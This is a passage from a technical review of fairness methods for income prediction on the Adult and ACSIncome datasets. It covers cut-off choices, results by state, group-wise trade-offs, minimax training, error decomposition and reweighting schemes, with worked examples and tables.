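- postprocessing with group-specific thresholds

The first finding is that achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more when the income cut-off was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. This is probably because few people in any group earned over $50,000, which limited how far apart the groups' selection rates could be initially. A method that loses almost no accuracy on *Adult* may therefore lose much more on a task where the cut-off is close to the median.

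Fairness measures also conflicted more as the cut-off rose, with the equal opportunity gap growing steadily when the reductions method enforced demographic parity. At high cut-offs, there were so few high earners that the confidence intervals for this gap became very wide, which made it hard to tell the methods apart.

The evidence is weaker for LFR than for the other two methods. Ding and colleagues tuned LFR only at the $50,000 cut-off, so some of its variation may come from poor tuning at the other cut-offs. But the unconstrained model's accuracy and gaps also varied substantially, so the choice of cut-off matters even without a fairness method.

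### ACSIncome

ACSIncome draws on the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Recipients must answer by law. Ding and colleagues kept respondents who were older than 16, usually worked at least one hour a week and had an income above $100. The ten features are age, class of worker (such as private employee or self-employed), education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the head of the household, weekly work hours, sex and race.

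They also released folktables, a Python package that downloads the survey and builds the task for any state or Puerto Rico, for any year from 2014 to 2018. Users can change the cut-off. Folktables renumbers the rows when it filters them, so using the new row numbers to look up incomes in the original file assigns people the wrong incomes without any warning. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) describes this mistake, which was confirmed when income showed almost no correlation with education or working hours. The row matching is worth checking before training any model.

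The standard cut-off is still $50,000, but by 2018 many more people earned that much. The base rate is 36.9%, compared with about 24% in *Adult*, so accuracies on the two datasets are hard to compare. Boosted trees reach 79.7% accuracy on ACSIncome and 86.4% on the *Adult* reconstruction, but they remove a similar share of the constant rule's errors, 45% and about 43% respectively. Logistic regression removes 38% on ACSIncome.

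More data did not narrow the difference in true-positive rates:

| Dataset | Records | True-positive rate, white | True-positive rate, Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult* reconstruction, 1994 | 49,531 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| ACSIncome, 2018 | 1,599,229 | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

Ding and colleagues contrast income prediction with face recognition, where enough data can in principle bring the error close to zero for every group. Ten features do not determine a person's income, so some errors will remain no matter how many records there are. Comparing the 1994 and 2018 data does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because $50,000 was a high income in 1994 but a much more ordinary one in 2018.

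### Who is worst off on ACSIncome

Results on ACSIncome often consist of only overall accuracy and a gap measure, which are not enough to identify the group with the lowest accuracy. Ding and colleagues also report true-positive rates by race, but not accuracy by race or sex. Kher and colleagues report the overall accuracy and demographic parity gap of 18 classifiers on the Californian data.

The share of each group earning more than $50,000 gives a clue to which group a classifier will predict least accurately. Among Californians in the 2018 data, *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* reports a mean income of $70,039 for white people and $50,985 for Black people, after limiting the influence of extreme earners. A minority of high incomes usually pulls the mean above the median, so most Black respondents probably earn less than $50,000. The cut-off is probably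 closer to the middle of the white distribution, which would make it harder to guess which side of it a white respondent falls on.

Suppose that 40% of white workers and 25% of Black workers nationally earn more than $50,000. With the true-positive rates in the table, missed high earners would lower accuracy by 13.4 points for white workers and 12.1 for Black workers. This 1.3-point difference is much smaller than the four points in the *Adult* calculation, and a modest difference in false-positive rates could reverse the order. White people and men could therefore plausibly have the lowest accuracy on ACSIncome, but a developer has to calculate accuracy for the model, state and groups in question to find out.

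Once the developer knows which group has the lowest accuracy, the next step is to find out why. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that unequal performance is not in itself evidence of a bad or unfair model. Even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ in their features or in how those features relate to the outcome. For example, if part-time workers' incomes are easy to predict and more women than men work part time, a model can be more accurate for women while treating part-time men and women identically.

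Their test for this has three steps:

1. Estimate, for every person in the test data, the probability that someone with those features belongs to the group.
2. Use these probabilities as weights, so that the whole population has the same mix of features as the group.
3. Compare the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on the group itself.

If the two results agree, the model performs differently on the group because the group has a different mix of features. If they disagree, the model performs differently for members of the group than for other people with similar features.

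Pfohl and colleagues applied the test to two tasks with Californian data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. Features explained more of the differences in performance between groups on ACSIncome than on a task of predicting who has public health insurance. This fits the view that unequal performance on income prediction comes largely from differences in people's jobs, hours and education. But a poorly fitted model can pass the test, because a model that uses little of the useful information may fail in the same way for everyone with the same features. The test also doesn't establish whether it is fair that one group has fewer well-paid jobs.

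### Results differ by state and change little over time

Ding and colleagues repeated their experiments on ACSIncome in each of the fifty states, using the same three interventions to reduce the demographic parity gap. LFR narrowed the gap by about ten points in some states and hardly at all in others. Postprocessing lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others, so someone who tested it in only one state could misjudge how much accuracy is lost elsewhere.

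They also trained models in one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap both changed substantially, and could do so in either direction. A model postprocessed to satisfy demographic parity in its training state often failed to satisfy it elsewhere. This is expected, because the thresholds that equalise selection rates depend on each group's score distribution, which differs between states.

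A developer with national data can train one model for the whole country or one for each state. In the comparison below, the gap is the share of white people predicted to have a high income minus the share of Black people:

| Method | Accuracy, one national model | Gap, one national model | Accuracy, separate state models | Gap, separate state models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained boosted trees | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
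| With LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| With postprocessing | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

With postprocessing, the state models are one point more accurate than the national model, and the gap remains close to zero. But the unconstrained models improve by about as much, so the gain seems to come from fitting each state separately and not from applying the fairness method state by state. Postprocessing lowers accuracy by about two and a half points for both the state and national models.

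The year the data came from mattered less than the place. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without an intervention. The test covers only four years, all during an economic expansion, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in a recession.

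Some of the variation between states may be due to chance. Ding and colleagues warn that a few states have very few respondents from some groups, which makes conclusions about those groups unreliable. Their experiments measured demographic parity and equal opportunity rather than worst-group accuracy, so the large differences between states do not show how much worst-group accuracy would vary. The differences are still a good reason to test it in several states.

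### A checklist for the data

Two studies that use ACSIncome can still involve different problems, so a developer should settle and report six things before training a model.

1. The cut-off, both in dollars and as a percentile within each group. Gardner and colleagues use $56,000 and 20 features for the task they call "ACS Income", so their accuracies are not comparable with those for the standard version.

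2. The state or states. Logistic regression is 81.8% accurate in California according to Kher and colleagues and 81.9% according to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), well above the national 77.1%. Location may not be the only reason, because Kher and colleagues also encoded categories such as occupation differently from Ding and colleagues.

3. The year, and whether the file covers one year or several. Pfohl and colleagues used a five-year Californian file, while most of the other results here come from the 2018 file alone. The developer should also decide whether to use the survey weights. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) leaves them out and accordingly limits its conclusions to the people in the filtered sample.

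4. The coding of race. The survey asks about race and Hispanic origin separately. Going by the race question alone, 121,006 of the roughly 195,700 Californians in the 2018 data are white, or about 62%. Kher and colleagues treat Hispanic people as a group of their own, and their white share is 42.5%. Tens of thousands of people therefore move from one group to another without any change in the underlying records.

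5. Whether the model receives the group attribute as a feature. Kher and colleagues trained boosted trees on Californian data with and without race. Accuracy was 82.2% in both cases, but the demographic parity gap was 40.5 points with race and 35.3 without it. Pfohl and colleagues likewise found only minor improvements from adding race and ethnicity. For their small "Other" group, the feature did not correct a mismatch between scores and actual incomes, although training a separate model for each group did.

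6. The number of test records in the smallest group. There are 8,557 Black people in the Californian data, so a 20% test set contains about 1,700. If half are women and three in ten of those women have high incomes, only about 260 Black high-earning women remain. Ten different predictions would then change that group's accuracy by nearly four points.

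## Fitting a strong unconstrained model first, and checking whether there is a trade-off at all

Raising worst-group accuracy lowers overall accuracy only if no single model is the best available for every group. A flexible model that can tell the groups apart can often learn a good rule for each of them. In that case, the model with the lowest average error also has the highest worst-group accuracy, and a fairness method would not improve either one. A developer should therefore fit a strong unconstrained model first.

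### Where the trade-off comes from

Imagine 800 workers in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, a quarter work short hours, half work medium hours and a quarter work long hours. The share with high incomes is 10% among short-hours workers and 90% among long-hours workers in both groups. Among medium-hours workers, it is 70% in group A but 30% in group B.

Suppose the model can only choose a cut-off in hours and predict a high income for everyone above it. The first three rows of the table show what it can achieve:

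| Rule | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income for medium and long hours | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| High income for long hours only | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| Random choice between these two rules | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Separate cut-off for each group | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The unconstrained model uses the first rule, which suits the larger group. The random choice raises worst-group accuracy by ten points and lowers overall accuracy by six. No other use of a single cut-off gives higher worst-group accuracy.

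The trade-off disappears when each group has its own cut-off for hours. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, can apply separate cut-offs by splitting people by group first and then by hours. Logistic regression can do it too if the group is one of its features, because the weight on the group shifts the cut-off. But it gives hours the same weight in both groups, so it would fail if long hours went with high incomes in one group and low incomes in the other.

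The law may rule out the last row. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex. People commonly read it as also forbidding different models for different groups.

Liang and colleagues describe how to find out what kind of conflict the features create. The developer finds the best model for each group and measures the error of both models on both groups. The features are *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model. They are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both models. The single cut-offs in the table are group-balanced, since the first two rules favour different groups.

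When the features are group-skewed, beyond a certain point the gap between the groups' errors shrinks only if both errors rise, so a concern for equality can justify a model that is worse for both groups. It can never do so when the features are group-balanced. Liang and colleagues kept this result in the final version of the paper, published in 2026.

They tried the check on two medical datasets. The first task was to predict which of 48,784 patients would have the most chronic illnesses. The error for Black patients was 4.2% under the model that was best for them and 4.9% under the model that was best for white patients. The error for white patients was below 2% under both models, so the features are group-skewed, meaning that one group has the lower error under either group's best model. The second dataset covers hospital readmissions among diabetes patients. The error was about 39% for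 both men and women, whether the model was the best one for men or for women, so there was almost no trade-off.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm can use group membership as an input and is otherwise unrestricted, the most accurate rule gives every group its lowest possible error, so worst-group accuracy is also as high as it can be. The remaining conflict is between equal accuracy across groups and the accuracy of the better-off group.

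### What better models, more records and more features can fix

Even with separate cut-offs, the predictions in the example are wrong for one worker in five. No model can improve on this using only group and hours, because workers who are identical in both can have different incomes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this kind of error from the kinds that a developer can reduce by changing the model or adding records. They imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples and taking the majority vote for each person as its typical prediction. The error then has three parts:

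- *noise*, the error that remains under the best possible prediction from the available features
- *bias*, the error that arises when the typical prediction differs from the best possible one
- *variance*, the error that arises when a model trained on one particular sample departs from the typical prediction

Write *N*ₖ, *B*ₖ and *V*ₖ for the averages of these parts over the members of group *k*. The group's expected error is *N*ₖ + *B*ₖ + *V*ₖ, and the gap between two groups is

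|(*N*₁ − *N*₂) + (*B*₁ − *B*₂) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂)|.

For yes-or-no predictions, the averages include weights that can be negative. For instance, if the typical prediction is not the best one, a model that differs from it makes the best prediction, so variance reduces the error.

Each part has its own remedy. The single cut-off is biased for medium-hours workers in group B, and a more flexible model removes that bias. More training records reduce variance. If the training data contained only ten medium-hours workers from group B, there would be about a one in twenty chance that more than half of them had high incomes, and a tree would then learn the wrong rule for such workers. Noise falls only if the developer measures something new, such as occupation.

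If the noise differs between groups, even the best possible model has an accuracy gap between them. Chen and colleagues show that a developer can then close the gap only by obtaining more information or by adding bias or variance. Most fairness methods add bias or variance, which Chen and colleagues think makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and the developer cannot measure any more useful features.

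A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled records. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because nobody knows the best possible prediction, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also describes. Comparing two models that use the same features avoids part of the problem, since the noise is the same for both.

Chen and colleagues applied this analysis to *Adult* using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, without sex as a feature. The error was 8.5 ± 6.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which would explain much of the gap. These estimates are rough, however. Another method gave an upper limit of 4% for men, which contradicts the first estimate, although this limit was still higher than the one for women.

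More records helped with a different gap. The forest missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and this difference shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. To predict what further data would do, Chen and colleagues fitted each group's error rates to a curve of the form

error = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*,

where *n* is the number of training records and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The curves suggest that the gap in missed high earners would level off at about four points and the gap in false positives at about eight.

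Chen and colleagues also looked for occupations where the model did especially badly for women. Among executives and managers, it missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the available features predict managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help. A fairness constraint would have narrowed the gap without revealing this possible cause.

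### When the unconstrained model is already minimax

*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary training already produces a minimax model under two conditions. Let *F* be the family of models that the developer searches.

The first condition is that the groups are recoverable from the features. For each group, *F* must contain a function that equals 1 for every member in the training data and 0 for everyone else. Including the group as a feature normally ensures this. The second condition is that *F* is rich enough to combine its own models. If *f*, *g* and *h* are in *F*, then so is

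*h*(*x*)*g*(*x*) + (1 − *h*(*x*))*f*(*x*),

where *x* stands for a person's features. If *h* is the function that identifies group *k*, this formula describes a model that uses *g* for group *k* and *f* for everyone else.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Let *f* be the unconstrained model, and suppose it is not the best model in *F* for some group *k*. Then *F* contains a model *g* with a lower error in that group.
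2. Combine the two, using *g* for group *k* and *f* for everyone else. By the two conditions, the combined model is also in *F*.
3. The combined model has a lower error than *f* in group *k* and the same error in every other group, so its average error is lower. But *f* has the lowest average error of any model in *F*, which is a contradiction.

So no model in *F* has a lower error than *f* in any group. None has a lower worst-group error, then, so *f* is minimax. It also satisfies the lexicographic rule, since the second-worst group's error cannot be lower either.

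With decision trees, the combined model is a tree that splits first on the group, with the tree for *g* on one branch and the tree for *f* on the other. Combining them adds a level, so trees limited to eight levels do not strictly meet the second condition, while trees of unlimited depth do. Singh and colleagues say that random forests, boosted trees and neural networks also meet it, but they concede it is difficult to check for any particular family. Linear models generally fail it, because a single weighted sum cannot use different weights for different groups.

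They also prove two results for cases where the group is not a feature. First, if some function in *F* picks out part of a group without including any outsiders, the unconstrained model is as accurate on that part as a model trained for the group alone. In *Adult*, for instance, the relationship value "Wife" could pick out married women. Second, if the features already contain everything the group could reveal about the label, and the unconstrained model makes the best possible prediction for every combination of features, then that model is minimax.

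All these results concern error on the training data, measured by the loss that training minimises. A very deep tree can memorise its training records and make no mistakes in any group, yet be much less accurate for one group on new records.

### The test on 36 datasets

Singh and colleagues therefore compared models in practice, using 36 combinations of dataset and grouping. They trained five types of model on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, with the group included as a feature. They compared these models with ones trained by the minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues, and with a separate model for each group.

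An ordinary significance test assumes that two methods perform equally well. If it finds no significant difference, the methods may be equally good, or there may be too little data to tell them apart. Singh and colleagues instead used an *equivalence* test, which assumes that the methods differ by at least one percentage point in worst-group accuracy unless the data rule this out. Their *non-inferiority* test likewise assumes that the unconstrained model is at least one point worse.

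Suppose the unconstrained model is 2 points better on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.5 points. It is then non-inferior but not equivalent. If the interval ran from 0.5 points worse to 0.5 points better, the model would be both non-inferior and equivalent. If it ran from 3 points worse to 3 points better, the data would establish neither.

The table gives the p-values for worst-group accuracy on the test records. We reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

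| Model type | Non-inferior to minimax | Equivalent to minimax | Equivalent to separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Linear support vector classifier | below 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0007 |
| Decision tree, eight levels | below 0.0001 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | below 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network | below 0.0001 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The unconstrained model was non-inferior to the minimax model for all five types, including the two linear ones, but the equivalence test did not establish equivalence for any of them. Since the non-inferiority test had already ruled out a loss of one point, equivalence could not be established because the unconstrained model might be more than a point better. The values of 0.99 and 0.92 imply that its average advantage was above one point for the linear support vector classifier and the neural network.

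An exact minimax model could not have a higher worst-group loss on the training data than the unconstrained model, so part of the unconstrained model's advantage may come from difficulty training the minimax models. Singh and colleagues suspect this for neural networks, where the minimax algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. The test therefore shows that ordinary training did about as well as one minimax algorithm, or better, but a better algorithm might still find an improvement.

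The results were less favourable for log loss, which measures the quality of predicted probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Singh and colleagues could not establish non-inferiority for logistic regression or the eight-level tree. For logistic regression, the p-value of 0.79 implies that the minimax model's worst-group log loss was better by more than the margin of 0.01 on average. So a simple model can have a trade-off in its scores even when the trade-off is not visible in accuracy.

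Singh and colleagues also varied the depth of the decision trees. They established non-inferiority in accuracy for trees with eight and four levels but not for trees with two. A two-level tree that splits on the group first has only one split left to classify each person. Another experiment removed the group from the features, using fewer datasets and no decision trees. The unconstrained model was still non-inferior to minimax on test accuracy for all four model types.

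The p-values probably overstate the certainty of these findings, because the tests treat the 36 datasets as independent. Twenty-four come from the American Community Survey, and many are the same records grouped once by sex and once by race. The tests also average over datasets, so minimax training could have helped on a few of them. Singh and colleagues had to leave out boosted trees, one of the strongest model types for income data, because the minimax algorithm stopped almost immediately with them.

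### Boosted trees against robust and fair methods

Gardner and colleagues tested boosted trees in a 2022 study that compared more than 340,000 configurations of 17 model classes on eight datasets, including *Adult* and a version of ACSIncome. Three of the classes were fairness methods built on boosted trees. Several others were neural networks with robust training objectives, such as Group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The ordinary tree-based models had no fairness objective.

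Tree-based models matched or beat the other methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap. On three of the four largest datasets, including ACSIncome, the boosted-tree program XGBoost was significantly better than Group DRO in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Tree-based models had lower worst-group accuracy than another method in only two cases, against a robust neural network on *Adult* and against a fairness constraint during training on a dataset about crime in US communities. Neither difference was statistically significant.

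Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy were also strongly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and methods, so tuning a model for overall accuracy usually improved its worst-group accuracy as well. The trees also took much less computing time to tune. On ACSIncome, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a single processor, or about seven seconds each. For one robust method, 3,250 configurations took 58 days of graphics-processor time, or about 26 minutes each.

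Gardner and colleagues used the robust objectives only with neural networks, because these objectives are incompatible with the usual way of training trees. They point out that their study therefore cannot separate the effect of the model type from the effect of the training objective. Trees may suit tabular data better, and a robust objective designed for trees might improve them further. Still, their results make boosted trees a stronger baseline for tabular data than an ordinary neural network or logistic regression.

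Neither study covered tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 73.7% for a robust method of adapting them, compared with 71.8% for Group DRO.

### When a trade-off remains

The theorem does not apply if the label helps define the groups. A function that could separate high-earning women from low-earning women would already predict their income perfectly. Singh and colleagues note that when Martinez and colleagues compared minimax with ordinary training, the differences were small except on datasets where the labels defined the groups.

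*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example with groups defined by race and income. The unconstrained model had a worst-group accuracy of 8%, and Group DRO raised it to 56%. But the baseline looks weak, because the boosted trees of Ding and colleagues identified about half of Black high earners without any fairness method. A stronger unconstrained model might therefore reduce the apparent benefit of Group DRO.

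The theorem also ignores estimation error, which can cause trouble when samples are small. A flexible model can in principle learn a separate rule for each group, but a small group may have too few records to learn its rule from. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate classifier for each group raised the error for both groups, since neither classifier could learn from the other group's records.

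*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (revised October 2026) analyses this problem for a single linear model that serves two groups. Estimation error can raise one group's error and lower the other's while hardly changing the weighted average that the developer is minimising. Collecting equally many records from each group does not always prevent this. In a simulation with 30 records per group, estimation error did more harm to the group whose features varied more. The paper also proves an upper bound on the distance from the intended point on the frontier. For large samples, halving this bound takes about four times as many records from each group.

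A developer can check for a trade-off by training one flexible model on everyone and a separate model for each group, then comparing them on validation data. If the separate model is clearly better for the worst-off group, the shared model is less accurate for that group than it could be. The first remedies to try are a more flexible shared model and, where the law allows it, adding the group as a feature. If the separate model is no better, the group may be close to the limit of what the features can predict, or it may have too few records. Retraining on larger and larger samples helps to tell these cases apart. If the group's error is still falling at the full sample size, more data should help, but if it has levelled off, the developer probably needs better features.

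## Reweighting the training data

A developer can leave the records and the learning algorithm alone and change only how much each record counts. Training then minimises the weighted sum of the losses,

*w*₁*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*ℓ*ₙ,

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on record *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. A record with a weight of 2 has the same influence as two identical records. The result depends on how the developer sets the weights, and the most common weights do not aim at worst-group accuracy.

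### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders call their scheme *reweighing*, while "reweighting" usually means any use of weights. Each record's weight depends on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose the training data contain 600 men, 240 of them high earners, and 400 women, 60 of them high earners:

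| | Records | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning men | 240 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 180 |
| Low-earning men | 360 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 420 |
| High-earning women | 60 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 120 |
| Low-earning women | 340 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 280 |

After weighting, high earners make up 180 of 600 men and 120 of 400 women, so both base rates are 30%. The group sizes and the overall base rate stay the same. For high earners, the formula simplifies to the overall base rate divided by the group's base rate, which is 30/40 for men and 30/15 for women.

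For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new training set in which each combination appears as often as its weight requires. One version duplicates or removes the records closest to the decision boundary first. With a decision tree on *Adult*, this version reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing gave a somewhat worse trade-off in these experiments.

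### Why reweighing need not help the worst-off group

Because base rates are equal in the weighted data, the model is less likely to predict high incomes more often for men than for women. Reweighing therefore tends to reduce the demographic parity gap, but its formula doesn't include error rates.

For a flexible model that knows each person's sex, reweighing acts like a separate threshold for each sex. Among men whose features give them a probability *p* of a high income, the high earners count for 0.75*p* in the weighted data and the low earners for 1.17(1 − *p*). The model predicts a high income only if the high earners count for more, which requires *p* to exceed 0.61. For women, the condition is 2.00*p* > 0.82(1 − *p*), or *p* above 0.29.

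If the original model's scores are true probabilities, a threshold of one half is already the most accurate for every group, so reweighing can raise worst-group accuracy only if they are not. Otherwise it lowers each group's accuracy or leaves it unchanged. On *Adult*, where accuracy is lowest for men, reweighing by sex makes the model less likely to predict a high income for a man, which is unlikely to improve accuracy for men.

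Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the same effect for logistic regression with group membership as a feature. Write logit(*p*) for ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. With enough data and a correctly specified model, reweighing changes the log-odds of everyone in group *k* by

logit(overall base rate) − logit(base rate of group *k*).

In the example, this lowers men's log-odds by 0.44 and raises women's by 0.89. The smaller group's log-odds change more because the overall base rate is closer to the larger group's.

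They tested the consequences on 3,000 simulated datasets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate. In one combination, the minority made up 20% of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighing roughly halved the demographic parity gap, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. It did not close the gap because its formula uses only the base rates. The log-odds of the two base rates differ by 0.34, but the log-odds of two people with the same features in different groups differed by 0.7.

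After reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's positive cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. That rise accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing in the gap between the groups' miss rates. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gaps would have seen an improvement with almost no downside.

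These simulations assume correct labels. If a group's base rate looks low because doctors have failed to diagnose its members, reweighing raises the group's predicted risk and may correct part of the error.

### What other fixed weights optimise

Developers also weight the data to balance the sizes of the groups, to balance every combination of group and label, or to give one group a fixed extra weight. The table shows each scheme applied to the same 1,000 people. The last column gives the thresholds that would have the same effect as the weights in a flexible model that takes each person's sex as an input.

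| Scheme | Weights for men (high, low earners) | Weights for women (high, low earners) | Weighted base rates (men, women) | Equivalent thresholds (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 40%, 15% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Reweighing | 0.75, 1.17 | 2.00, 0.82 | 30%, 30% | 0.61, 0.29 |
| Balanced groups | 0.83, 0.83 | 1.25, 1.25 | 40%, 15% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Balanced groups and labels | 1.04, 0.69 | 4.17, 0.74 | 50%, 50% | 0.40, 0.15 |
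| Triple weight on women | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 40%, 15% | 0.50, 0.50 |

Balancing the groups minimises the unweighted average of the two groups' losses, so women count as much as men despite their smaller number. Tripling women's weight makes their average loss count twice as much as men's, as if women were two-thirds of the population. Balancing groups and labels minimises the average loss over the four combinations of group and label. If the loss is the error rate, this maximises the average of both groups' true-positive rates and true-negative rates (1 minus the false-positive rate). This weighting suits a developer who defines groups by attribute and label together, although one combination can still have a high loss when the average is low.

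Weights that depend only on the group don't change the best rule for each group. They affect the model only if the groups have to share a rule, as in the earlier example of a single cut-off for hours. If each worker in the smaller group B has less than four times the weight of a worker in group A, the model keeps the cut-off that suits group A. Above four times, it switches to the one that suits group B. Worst-group accuracy is 60% either way. At exactly four times, the ratio that balances the groups, the two cut-offs tie, and only choosing between them at random raises worst-group accuracy above 60%.

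If the weights depend on the label as well as the group, the trained model may not be on the Pareto frontier. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* explains that the training objective is then no longer a weighted sum of the group losses, so another model might have a lower loss for one group and no higher loss for any other.

Some schemes change the weight of only one combination of group and label. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) addresses data in which some positive members of a disadvantaged group are wrongly labeled negative. Its method raises the weight of that group's positive examples until the group's weighted base rate matches the other group's. In the income example, each high-earning woman would get a weight of 3.78, which raises women's weighted base rate to 40%, the rate for men. All other weights would stay at 1. This makes sense if some high-earning women are wrongly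 recorded as low earners, but not merely because women earn less.

### Why simple models react more

Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training record. A straight line, for example, cannot fit a curved pattern everywhere, so extra weight on some records makes the line fit better there and worse elsewhere. Weights have little effect on a model that classifies every training record correctly, because it has no errors on the heavily weighted records to reduce.

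In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large model parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that on data with overlapping classes, a linear model still favoured the more heavily weighted label at the end of training.

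In income data, high and low earners can have similar recorded characteristics. If a decision tree puts ten women in the same final branch and four of them are high earners, their unweighted score is 40% and the tree predicts a low income. The reweighing weights raise the score to 62%, so the tree predicts a high income instead. But if the tree keeps splitting until each woman has her own branch, the weights don't change its predictions for them.

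Ionescu and colleagues compared models on data with numerical features, using mostly default settings. The table shows how reweighing changed a minority's miss rate:

| Model | Minority with the higher base rate | Minority with the lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 points | −11.2 points |
| Neural network | +5.8 points | −10.9 points |
| Random forest | +5.0 points | −7.5 points |
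| Decision tree | +4.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Boosted trees | +3.9 points | −5.4 points |

Reweighing changed the tree-based models less, partly because their miss rates differed less between groups beforehand. When the minority had the higher base rate, the single decision tree started with almost no gap in miss rates, and reweighing created one of 4.3 points. A developer who starts from well-tuned boosted trees should therefore expect smaller changes than studies of logistic regression report, and should check for a gap before reweighing.

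### Searching for better weights

Newer methods choose the weights by testing the models they produce. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random weights between 0 and 2 for each combination of group and label, trains a model with each set, and keeps the sets that give the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. It then mixes and slightly alters these to make new sets. On eleven public datasets, the evolved weights often gave better trade-offs than reweighing or equal weights, most clearly when the aim was demographic parity and less consistently when it was similar miss rates. Saini and colleagues drew the final frontier of best trade-offs from test results for every set of weights they had tried, which favours a method that tries many.

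BADR, the method that *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* introduces, gives each group one weight regardless of label, so that the model stays on the frontier of group losses. It is a *bilevel* method, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The inner one fits a model to the weighted data, and the outer one looks for the weights whose fitted model does best on a chosen fairness measure. To avoid refitting the model from scratch for every set of weights, BADR repeats three small steps:

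1. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
2. Update an estimate of how a change in the weights would change the fitted model.
3. Move the weights in the direction that improves the fairness measure, keeping them non-negative with a sum of one.

The main accuracy comparison used logistic regression to predict employment and long commutes on 102 datasets from the American Community Survey. BADR reduced a measure of individual unfairness to 0.295, compared with 0.318 to 0.347 for four alternatives, including minimax training. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, within the alternatives' range of 75.9% to 76.4%. The comparison does not include worst-group accuracy. It also lacks a true unconstrained model, because the "uniform" alternative gives each group's average loss equal weight. This weighting matters little when the groups are men and women, which are similar in size, but it could matter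 when the groups are defined by race.

The search can also get stuck in a local minimum, since the fairness measure often had several as the weights varied. On a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, the version that refits the model each time ran out of memory at 25,000 records. Data for a large state would need the three-step version with small random batches.

Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, change the loss itself. They replace each record's loss *ℓ* with

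(1 + *ℓ*)^(1 + *β*) / (1 + *β*),

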